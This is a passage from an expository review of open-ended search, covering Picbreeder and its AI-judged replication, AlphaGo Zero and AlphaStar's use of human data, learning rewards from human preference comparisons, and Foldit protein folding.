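Later work still used Picbreeder's pictures as targets, and matched them or came much closer. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried quality-diversity search in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* In this family of methods, which includes MAP-Elites, a picture competes only with others of its own type. They report that it far outperformed objective-based search in matching user-evolved pictures.

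This supports Woolley and Stanley's stepping-stone argument, which predicts that keeping unlike forms helps. But it weakens their case against targets, because this program also had a fixed picture to match. The original runs failed because they kept images only for resembling the target, not because they had one.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network of fixed structure instead of evolving one. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths to reduce the error. The network reproduced the Skull exactly. An ordinary method aimed directly at the picture can therefore produce it, although 20 evolutionary runs could not.

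Kumar and colleagues were more interested in what was inside the network. Since every node in a CPPN computes a value for every pixel, they could display each node's contribution as a picture. To compare the Picbreeder network with the trained one, they first rewrote it in the layered form of a conventional network without changing what it computes. Both networks produce the same skull, but the Picbreeder network builds it from a few reusable parts. In the trained network, several separate pieces do the same job (Kumar and colleagues call this "fractured"), and a piece that does one job also interferes with others ("entangled"). For example, if one network has a single node for symmetry and another draws the two cheeks separately, changing one connection could widen the whole face in the first but make it lopsided in the second.

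They also varied the strength of individual connections and looked at how the picture changed. The Picbreeder network was much better at producing meaningful variations. That helps the search continue, because a skull that mutates into other sensible faces is a better parent than an identical skull that mutates into a mess.

The comparison does not isolate taste as the cause. The Picbreeder network grew from a tiny one by occasional additions, while gradient descent trained a network with a fixed structure, so the two approaches differ in method as well as in whether they had a target. Woolley and Stanley kept the method constant in their experiment, but their evidence about the networks' internal structure is mostly network size. Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than conventional training. They accept that their pictures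 are a toy case and regard the relevance to large AI models as a hypothesis.

### What the users' taste contributed

Picbreeder's users chose every parent, and they mostly chose what they liked. The search that failed scored images by their resemblance to one finished picture. If anything, the case counts in favour of human preference, provided that different people can follow different preferences and change their minds.

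It is harder to tell why the results differed, because Woolley and Stanley removed the human judge, introduced a target, and removed the chance to branch from other people's pictures all at once. One user bred the Eye alone in 12 generations, so that picture, at least, did not need a crowd. People's skill at spotting promising pictures might also explain the results, as a similar skill partly did when people helped robots through mazes. However, Woolley and Stanley note that users who arrive wanting a particular picture often find the site frustrating, while novices with no expectations frequently find something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This suggests that people lose much of their advantage when they take on a target, but the evidence comes from experience with the site rather than a controlled test.

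The experiment also did not test selection by fixed preferences, such as a program that ranks every picture by the average user's taste. This program would have no target, but it would also remove the disagreement between users. The figures on top-rated pictures and their parents suggest that it would discard many useful ancestors unless it also kept pictures that only one or two people liked.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the pictures that users rejected. Secretan and colleagues say that the server kept every picture from every generation of a session, but their statistics cover only published pictures. They leave out intermediate pictures and sessions that users abandoned because they disliked the outcome. The surviving data have a similar limit. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which repeated Picbreeder with AI models in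 place of people, used 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

Somebody liked every ancestor in those records enough to keep it. The crescent, the doughnut and the dish led to the Skull because users happened to find them attractive. If some other remarkable picture could be reached only through a form that everybody found dull, no user would have bred it, and the records would not show that it was missing. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to breed from the pictures that users passed over and see whether people liked the descendants.

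## Picbreeder repeated with AI judges in place of people

Woolley and Stanley tried to breed Picbreeder's pictures automatically, replacing the users with a score for resemblance to a target picture. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with the same kind of network, the same breeding method and a shared archive, but replaced the users with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. The models chose which pictures to breed, with no target picture. This let the researchers change one feature of the judges at a time, which nobody could do with Picbreeder's visitors.

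### How the agents bred pictures

Each AI user, which Earle and colleagues call an agent, starts a session with 100 pictures from the archive in five groups of 20: the top-rated, the best-rated of the recent ones, the most branched, the latest and a random draw. The agent branches from one of them or starts from random networks. It then breeds pictures for 20 generations, with 15 on each screen, and publishes one with a title. A separate copy of the model, which has no record of the session, rates samples of the archive from 1 to 5. These ratings determine which pictures appear as top-rated in later sessions.

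The default judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the current screen and the one before it. Each run produced 2,000 pictures, one per session, and Earle and colleagues made six runs of every set-up. They compared the results with the surviving human archive.

They fixed the session length because agents that could decide when to publish did so quickly and stopped. Twenty generations is just under the human average, but half of the human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

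The agents were also instructed to evolve pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects, whereas Picbreeder's visitors could breed whatever they liked, and "Cool Pattern" was one of their ten most common labels. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the Japanese company that took part in the work, describes a search with no target image and no explicit definition of progress. The instruction is much looser than a target picture, since a fox and a car both satisfy it, but it pushes the search towards the familiar whatever the model's own taste is.

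### What the measures count

Three of the four measures depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a picture or a piece of text. Similar things get similar lists, so the distance between two lists, treated as points in space, indicates how different the two things are.

Semantic recall measures how well an archive depicts a list of 1,824 nouns. For each noun, the program finds the closest picture in the archive, then combines the results. An archive full of excellent fox pictures does well on "fox" and badly on almost every other noun. The paper defines the measure as a distance, which would make lower values better, but it reports higher values as better, so the published figures are evidently similarities.

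Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures spread. The program starts from one picture, adds the picture furthest from it, then the one furthest from both, and continues until it has 100 representatives. The score is the smallest radius at which equal spheres around the representatives contain every picture. With two representatives and pictures at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, the program might start at 0, add 10 and need a radius of 2. If the last picture were at 3, a radius of 1 would be enough. Fifty extra copies of the picture at 1 would change neither result, so coverage doesn't measure how much of an archive is repetition.

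Semantic coverage is calculated the same way, but from captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and a second model turns the captions into points.

Earle and colleagues drew a family tree of the published pictures, linking each to the one it branched from, and calculated the tree's balance, an index that is higher when descendants are spread evenly among the branches. Random choice gets the highest score because it favours no picture over another. A higher value is therefore not necessarily better, and the useful comparison is with the human archive.

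The main results, as listed on the project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), are averages over the six runs:

| Who or what chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| One default judge | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
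| Default judge, 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Default judge, all selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
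| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

### One judge and its favourites

The default judge made recognisable pictures. Its semantic recall was 0.087, close to the human 0.089 and well above the 0.080 of random choice. But its visual coverage was 0.614, about the same as random choice at 0.612 and below the human 0.681. Despite similar coverage, random choice produced mostly meaningless pictures, while the judge produced meaningful ones with dozens of trivial variations on the same form.

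Earle and colleagues call this mode collapse, which means that a model keeps producing a few kinds of answer when many would be acceptable. Soda-can tabs, masks, cars, fish bones, geese and foxes each filled whole regions of at least one archive.

The family trees suggest how this happened. The default judge's tree was much less balanced (0.235) than the human one. Agents repeatedly branched from the same pictures and started from scratch less often than people did.

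Every published picture stayed available in the archive, and each session opened with 20 of them chosen at random. The search still narrowed because the agents kept returning to a few favourites, and an archived picture can serve as a stepping stone only if someone is willing to start from it.

Different models favoured different images. The newer Gemini 3 Pro often kept selecting mushroom-like forms and did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fill the archive with dense abstract patterns, and two open models from the Qwen3-VL family produced almost nothing else. Assigning each agent one of several Gemini models at random also gave lower semantic recall than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

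### Random choices

Earle and colleagues suspected that people sometimes choose on a whim and that models do this less. To imitate this, they replaced a share of the agent's selections with random ones. When 25 per cent were random, or about five selections per session, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no loss of recall. But the pictures tended to be less sharp, and recall fell with higher shares of random selections.

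Randomness barely affected which pictures' descendants survived. Tree balance rose only from 0.235 to 0.249, and it reached 0.275 when every selection within a session was random and the model chose only the starting picture and the ratings. The pictures looked more varied but still came from a few ancestors. Even with an archive full of noisy pictures to choose from, the model clearly favoured one. Random mutation and selection can carry a line further from its starting point, but they don't help lines that are never chosen as starting points.

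Runs with fully random selection had a recall of 0.082, slightly higher than complete randomness, and produced a few recognisable forms. The choice of starting point alone therefore steers the search a little.

### Memory and the soda cans

Agents with no memory beyond the current screen often published duplicates, and visual coverage dropped to 0.527, well below random choice. Letting them see one earlier step was enough for them to detect that they were repeating themselves, and coverage rose to 0.614.

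More memory lowered both recall and visual coverage. With two steps, recall fell to 0.083 and visual coverage to 0.583. With ten, recall was 0.079, just below random choice, and visual coverage was 0.512, the lowest of any set-up. Some of the pictures were still good. Several runs filled up with soda cans seen from above, many of them almost photorealistic, which hardly ever appeared with other memory lengths. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* shows a list of the top-rated pictures from one such run, and every one is a soda-can lid with the maximum rating of 5.

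Earle and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long record of its own choices starts to agree with itself and pursues the goal it has already settled on. The experiment does not test this, and the ratings may also have contributed to the focus on soda cans. The raters were copies of the same model and rated the same cans highly. Since each session opens with 20 top-rated pictures, later agents in that run presumably first saw a panel of soda-can lids. Human users have more varied tastes, so some would have tired of soda cans even if others loved them.

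Earle and colleagues write that variety was highest when agents remembered the whole session, but their table does not support this. Visual coverage was 0.595, below the default's 0.614, and semantic coverage was practically the same. Agents with full memory had an extra instruction to explain how their chosen picture differed from those already in the archive, so any improvement over ten steps could have come from that instruction instead of memory.

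### Ten tastes and a thousand

To imitate a community with varied tastes, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 short personality traits. Before each session, the program drew one trait from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000 and added it to the agent's instructions. One agent searched for "the dry red color of terracotta clay", and another liked the look of bad analogue television reception.

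Using ten personalities did not widen the search. Visual coverage was 0.605 with ten personalities and 0.614 with the default judge, a difference that could be chance given the standard error of 0.012 for the ten-personality runs. Earle and colleagues think each personality settled in its own part of the archive. The terracotta agent, for example, published many nearly identical reddish swatches.

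They attribute this to each agent seeing only 100 pictures before branching. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pictures and the 100 are a random sample. With ten personalities, each has made about 100 of the pictures, so an agent will see around ten made to its own taste and can continue from one of them. With 1,000 personalities, each has made about one, so an agent has a one in ten chance of seeing its own and usually has to start from a picture that suits another personality. The real samples favoured popular and recent pictures, so these numbers are approximate.

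Earle and colleagues hope this friction could produce bolder departures, because an agent has to turn material it dislikes into something it likes. Much the same happened on Picbreeder when Stanley turned someone else's alien face into a car. With 1,000 personalities, visual coverage rose to 0.665, and semantic coverage was 0.734, about the same as the human score of 0.730.

Yet 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in these archives were unreadable, usually grey patterns of fine detail that were virtually absent from other set-ups. They resemble pictures that other researchers evolved to fool image-recognition networks, which label them confidently although people see nothing in them. An agent looking for "bad analog TV reception" can find it in noise, and an agent with another abstract trait may see something else in it. These patterns also had the highest semantic coverage by a wide margin,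 probably because the captioning model described them in many different ways. The match with the human archive therefore comes partly from pictures that a person could not read.

The runs with 100 personalities are better evidence that several tastes help. They did not produce a large number of unreadable patterns, yet they reached the human level of recall (0.089) and closed about two-thirds of the gap in visual coverage between the default judge and the human archive. They closed only about two-fifths of the gap in semantic coverage, slightly less than making a quarter of the selections random did.

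Tree balance in these runs was 0.473, well above the human 0.363 and closer to random choice. Human users had favourites too, and the archive from ten personalities had the most human-like tree, at 0.373. Earle and colleagues guess that thousands of people used Picbreeder, but Secretan and colleagues counted about 500 registered users by 2010, one of whom had published a third of the pictures. In the run with 1,000 personalities, each personality took part in about two sessions, which is unlike the Picbreeder community. A few dedicated users who work on their own ideas for a long time, alongside many occasional users, might be a better model, but Earle and colleagues did not try it.

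They also did not establish that friction caused the improvement. They say more analysis is needed to find out whether 1,000 personalities also divide the archive into private regions, only smaller ones. One test of the friction explanation would be to run 1,000 personalities again but always show each agent its own earlier work. If the gain disappeared, friction would be the likely cause.

### Smaller steps between pictures

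Earle and colleagues also compared two lines of descent that ended in similar cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents' line included pictures titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament", and stayed close to cars from the second picture on. Sakana AI concludes that people are better at noticing a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger conceptual leap, while agents tend to refine an idea they already have.

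This is only one pair of lineages, which Earle and colleagues selected because the final cars were alike. The different session lengths also complicate the comparison. Both lineages show only published pictures. A person could breed for hundreds of generations between two of them, but an agent had to publish after 20. Some of the human leaps may therefore have been gradual changes over many unpublished generations.

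The network behind Picbreeder's Skull was tidier inside than the copy that Kumar and colleagues trained. Part of that tidiness may come from growing a network in small steps, whether people or AI agents choose the pictures. The agents bred a cruder skull with Picbreeder's method. When Earle and colleagues varied its connections one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, whereas the trained copy broke up. But no single connection in the agents' skull opened the mouth or closed an eye, as single connections did in the skull that people bred. The comparison involves only one skull of each kind, and the agents' skull was not the same picture.

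### What the experiment leaves open

AI judges can agree with a person on most pictures and still steer a search toward different ones. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack (2026) had an artist rank 100 abstract line drawings from the artist's own program, using 1,500 pairwise comparisons. A small vision-language model from the Qwen3-VL family judged every pair. The two rankings correlated at 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. But the reported overlap scores imply that the two top tens shared only about one drawing, and the two top twenties about nine.

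The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the set mixed carefully chosen designs with random ones, many of them poor, and a judge that can recognise a mess will get much of the order right. The top of the ranking matters most in evolution, since those designs become parents. When the artist let the model choose the parents, the designs often became too dark and dense after several generations, and instructing the model to avoid this did not fully solve the problem. Krol and McCormack studied one artist and one drawing program, but the drift resembles what happened when Earle and colleagues used small models from the same family.

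The experiment also cannot show that preference training causes the narrowing. Earle and colleagues speculate that models may be less whimsical because developers have trained them to be helpful on tasks with verifiable answers, which differs from training them on what people like. To test either explanation, they would have needed to have the same model act as the user before and after the relevant training, a comparison researchers have made for text.

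An AI judge could also favour familiar things because of its original training data, before anyone had trained it on preferences. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau in which an image generator and an image describer each worked from the other's output. Whatever the starting prompt, the pictures soon converged on a few generic themes such as city scenes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, although no judge was choosing favourites. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that the same thing happened with four other generators and four other describers. Hintze attributes most of the convergence to the training data, which reflect what people take pictures of. Hintze and colleagues did not test this by changing the data, however, and producing pictures is a different task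 from choosing between them.

The measures have a similar bias. Semantic recall counts only resemblance to things on a list of nouns, so a beautiful abstract picture adds little to the score. Semantic coverage relies on captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that did most of the judging. If the model misses a difference between two pictures, that difference may not affect which one it picks for breeding or how it captions them. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each strange pattern several times to see whether the descriptions agree.

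They also suggest studies in which people judge the archives or use the rebuilt site. Giving people on that site the agents' instructions and the same 20-generation sessions would provide the missing control. The present comparison is between agents that had to publish something familiar on schedule and volunteers who could breed anything and leave when they liked.

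## Game and robot agents: human examples and comparisons as a head start and a limit

Picbreeder has no score, so Earle and colleagues could show that their agents' pictures were less varied than people's, but not that they were worse. Games have winners, so researchers can train one program with human guidance and another without it, and see which plays better.

A program can imitate people by learning to predict what a human player would do in each situation. It can also learn from comparisons, where people watch short clips of the program's behaviour and pick the better one. Imitation teaches the program what people do, whether or not they like it. With comparisons, the program learns what people approve of, but they can only choose among the clips they see. Researchers usually combine either method with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to earn more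 of a numerical reward.

### Go: a lead that lasted less than a day

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Lee had won 18 international titles. One of AlphaGo's neural networks had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games.

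AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, $p$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, following the moves that look promising more often than the others. Because this search looks ahead, its own move probabilities, $\pi$, are usually better than the network's. When the game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

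$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then provides better moves to learn from. Nobody judges individual moves. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always equally strong, so even random play produces wins to learn from. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves the network would ignore.

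Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate human players using a collection of amateur games. The imitator was stronger at first, when AlphaGo Zero was still placing stones at random, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. The imitator remained better at predicting professional players' moves, giving the highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3 per cent of positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3 per cent for a larger version after 40 days.

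Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may differ in kind from human play. But a program that had never seen a professional game still chose the professional's move about half the time, from as many as 361 points on the board, so the two styles have a lot in common. It was also better at forecasting who would win professional games, with an error of 0.177 against the imitator's 0.207. (The text of the paper has this the other way round, but its table gives these figures.)

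AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That result is weaker evidence about human data than it looks, because the earlier version also had an older network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

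A better comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. Master also used hand-designed board features, so human games may not explain the whole gap. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games didn't limit a program to human strength if it then trained against itself.

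AlphaGo Zero's openings show more directly what happened to human knowledge. Joseki are standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. During training, AlphaGo Zero found five that are common in professional play. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours an invasion of the corner that professionals also play. It later favoured a variation that professionals had not known, so in this case it learned a human sequence and then went beyond it. However, Silver and colleagues tracked how often a handful of sequences appeared and did not measure how varied the openings were overall, so AlphaGo Zero could have played better openings than people while using fewer of them.

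*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### StarCraft II: human play as a supply of stepping stones

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that a player has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, including passing.

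To show why random exploration fails, Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often. Aircraft help only after a long and precise series of actions, which the agent is very unlikely to find by chance. This is the same kind of deception as in the row of six points, but the stretch of lower scores can last for thousands of steps.

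AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. This alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then used human data in three ways during reinforcement learning. It started from the imitating network. It was penalised more as its choices of action moved away from the imitator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Finally, it received a reward for following a strategy sampled from the human games, such as the order in which a player had put up the first 20 buildings and units.

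Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses by adding them one at a time. On their Elo scale, a player that never acts scores 0.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418, so the agent with no human data had hardly learned to play. Starting from imitation helped enormously, but reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to that. A KL penalty for departing from human play then raised the score by another 380. Vinyals and colleagues say the penalty kept a wide variety of strategies in use throughout training. Without it, an agent has little reason to keep practising a strategy that is currently losing. Developers use the same sort of penalty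 when they train language models with rewards, and in both cases its effect on variety depends on how varied the reference model is.

A limit based on human playing speed may also have kept the search broad. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Doubling this limit lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, and Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may have perfected small manoeuvres instead of learning different strategies.

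These tests used one map, one match-up and a fixed amount of training. The agent with no human data might have improved with more training or a better way of exploring, but it was so far behind that longer training alone would probably not have closed the gap. The order of the rows also affects the size of each gain.

In the full AlphaStar system, Vinyals and colleagues kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a "league" of almost 900 players. The main agents practised against these copies and against other agents, called exploiters, that were trained to find weaknesses. Adding the exploiters raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824 points. The frozen copies served as opponents, not as starting points. When Vinyals and colleagues restarted an exploiter, they reset it to the network that imitated people. DeepMind (2019) also reports that league training began only with agents trained on human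 games. AlphaStar's searches therefore kept starting from human play.

The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. We don't know whether the penalty eventually limited their play. To find out, researchers could remove it once an agent was strong and see whether the agent found better strategies or forgot the ones it had.

### Learning a reward from short clips

Imitation requires someone who can do the task. Nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip with the joints of a one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts is closer to one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents without showing them a score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

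A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward $\hat r$ to every moment of behaviour, and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the totals:

$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

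If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random in one comparison out of ten, which lowers this to 71 per cent. The agent trains to maximise the predicted reward, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and their comparisons update the model. People judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent does.

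Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. For standard tasks, they mostly used contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description, and they compared the results with reinforcement learning on the task's built-in reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward.

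Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback did better than the built-in reward. The game gives points for overtaking, which an agent driving at random rarely manages, but people also preferred clips in which the car was making progress towards overtaking. Similarly, users in the maze experiments kept robots that had reached a junction even though they were no closer to the exit. On Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with more points never matched agents trained on the points themselves, and feedback from real people usually worked about as well as the simulated judge's or slightly worse.

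Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The explanation for Enduro is more convincing because a similar thing happened with Ant, a four-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues asked the contractors to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, and the contractors' feedback worked significantly better than the simulated judge's.

### People can compare only what the agent does

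The clips come from the agent's current behaviour, which limits what people can ask for. Suppose a robot in a maze always turns left. The judge sees two left turns and picks the neater one, the reward model learns what a neat left turn looks like, and the robot gets better at turning left. The next two clips also show left turns, so the judge never gets to choose a right turn, even though they might have preferred one. This differs from the stepping-stone argument, in which selection discards a useful form, because here the judge never sees the form.

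Collecting all the comparisons in advance does not solve this. Christiano and colleagues tried it with a simulated judge, using only clips from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it played endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Judges therefore need to see clips of the agent's current behavior, even though those clips may all look alike.

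*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that when an agent has explored little, clips of its play are so similar that a person's choice between them carries hardly any information. The method therefore starts the agent from human demonstrations and then uses comparisons to improve on them. As in StarCraft, human examples took the agent to places it would not have found by itself.

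A newer approach trains several agents at once and pushes them apart. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, use three agents that share one reward model. One agent, the anchor, only maximises the predicted reward. Each of the others, numbered $i$, maximises

$$\hat r + \lambda\,\log q(i\mid s)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a separate network, given only the situation $s$, correctly identifies agent $i$ as the one that reached it, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. If the network does no better than chance among the three agents, $q$ is one-third, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the second term is about −0.55. If $q$ is 0.9, the term is about −0.05. Each agent therefore gains by going where the others don't, so people compare clips that differ visibly.

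In one navigation task, the first four comparisons led both this three-agent method and QPA, a leading single-agent method, to favour the wrong corner of the map. After 20 comparisons, QPA still favoured that corner, while one of the three agents had found the way to the correct one. On average, the three agents did much better than QPA with only four comparisons (−211 against QPA's −406, where higher is better), but QPA was slightly ahead with ten. In a maze task, the three agents came last of five methods with eight comparisons and first with 20. These averages come from five runs each and vary widely, so only the larger gaps are reliable.

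The advantage was clearest when the simulated judge made mistakes. Driss and colleagues had it answer at random whenever two clips were nearly equally good. On a walking task, with the margin for "nearly equal" set at 10 per cent, the three agents reached a score of about 750, against about 400 for QPA. With a perfect judge, the two methods scored about the same on the walking and running tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge easier choices. The experiments did not include human judges.

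Driss and colleagues also found that using several reward models is not enough. When they gave each agent its own reward model, without the bonus for being different, the models became very similar and the results were close to QPA's. Christiano and colleagues had earlier trained three reward models and chosen clips on which the models disagreed, which made performance worse on some tasks.

The method widens the search only near what already scores well. An agent gets the bonus only while its predicted reward is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. If the anchor were at B in the row of six points, with a score of 5, an agent that moved to C would score 4 and lose the bonus, and the predicted reward would pull it back to B. The agents would stay there unless new comparisons changed the scores. After each round of feedback, the program also copies the anchor's network into the other agents,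 so unusual behaviour doesn't survive for long. The simulated judge had a single fixed taste, so these experiments tested whether a search can find what one judge wants, not whether it can serve people who disagree.

### When human guidance becomes a limit

Whether an agent needs human guidance seems to depend on whether small improvements help without it. In Go, a slightly better move makes a win slightly more likely, so an agent could learn from self-play without human examples and overtake one that only copied people. In StarCraft, a half-learned strategy usually makes the agent play worse, so it needed examples from people who had already learned the strategy. Human data limited the search when agents were trained only by imitation. When reinforcement learning followed, as in AlphaGo Master, the program went beyond human play, although a program that began without human games did better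 still.

Imitation is only partial evidence about preference. A Go professional plays a standard opening because it has worked, and would probably give it up for a better one. Records of games mix knowledge, habit and taste, so a program that copies them inherits the gaps in what people know as well as their likes. AlphaGo Zero's new openings, for example, were missing from human play because of such a gap, not because players had rejected them as ugly.

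Comparisons are closer to preference than examples are, but Christiano and colleagues told their judges what the task was. A judge asked to look for a backflip may reward a clumsy half-turn they would not otherwise have chosen.

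## Foldit, Eterna and Quantum Moves: did players widen scientific search?

Scientists have also turned research problems into online games. Players fold proteins in Foldit, design RNA molecules in Eterna and move a simulated atom from one place to another in Quantum Moves. A formula or a laboratory test determines how good their solutions are, whereas Christiano and colleagues relied on people to judge which of two clips was better. The games can therefore show whether human hunches about how to reach a solution widen a search when taste doesn't affect the scoring.

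### Foldit and the swapped strand

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, its native structure. The program Rosetta searches for this shape by calculating the energy of each shape it tries. The native structure almost always has the lowest energy, but energy is a poor guide during the search, because atoms that sit too close together can raise it sharply even when the rest of the shape is nearly right. There are also many possible shapes to search, since even a small protein has about 1,000 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to bend and turn.

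In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, the biochemist recalls that volunteers lent his group their home computers for these calculations and watched the folding on a screen saver. Some wrote that the computer was not doing a very good job and that they could do better. Baker and a computer scientist then had the idea of turning the folding into a game.

Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) describe Foldit in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*. The player sees a wrongly folded protein and its score, which is the Rosetta energy with its sign reversed, so an energy of −243 counts as 243 points. The player can pull on the chain, rotate a helix, tie two parts together with "rubber bands" or freeze a part in place. Automatic tools adapted from Rosetta make fine adjustments, such as repacking the side chains that stick out from the backbone. Colours and symbols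 mark clashing atoms, empty holes and water-repelling amino acids that should be buried inside. Players can also lower the penalty for clashes to move parts more freely.

Cooper and colleagues posted ten puzzles based on proteins whose structures were not yet public. They compared the best-scoring player solution with the best-scoring result from Rosetta's "rebuild and refine" procedure, which started from the same models. The table gives the distance between each result and the native structure in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), averaged over one carbon atom per amino acid. Lower values are better.

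| Protein | Amino acids | Players | Rosetta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2kpo | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2kky | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 2kpt | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3epu | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 3lur | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2kpm | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 3nuf | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2kk1 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 2ki0 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 2knr | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

Foldit players did better than Rosetta on the first five proteins, by a wide margin on the first two. The two did about equally well on the next three. Rosetta came closer on the last two, but its answers were still basically wrong.

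In the protein 2kpo, stretches of the chain called strands lie side by side to form a sheet. In the starting model, the end strand was swapped with its neighbour. To fix this, a player has to unravel part of the structure, which raises the energy, and then put the strands back in the right order. Cooper and colleagues traced two hours of the top-scoring player's work. The energy rose while the player moved the strand into place and fell once the strands paired correctly. Rosetta also produced some partly swapped structures but discarded them because their energy was too high. Its best-scoring result was further from the native structure than its starting model.

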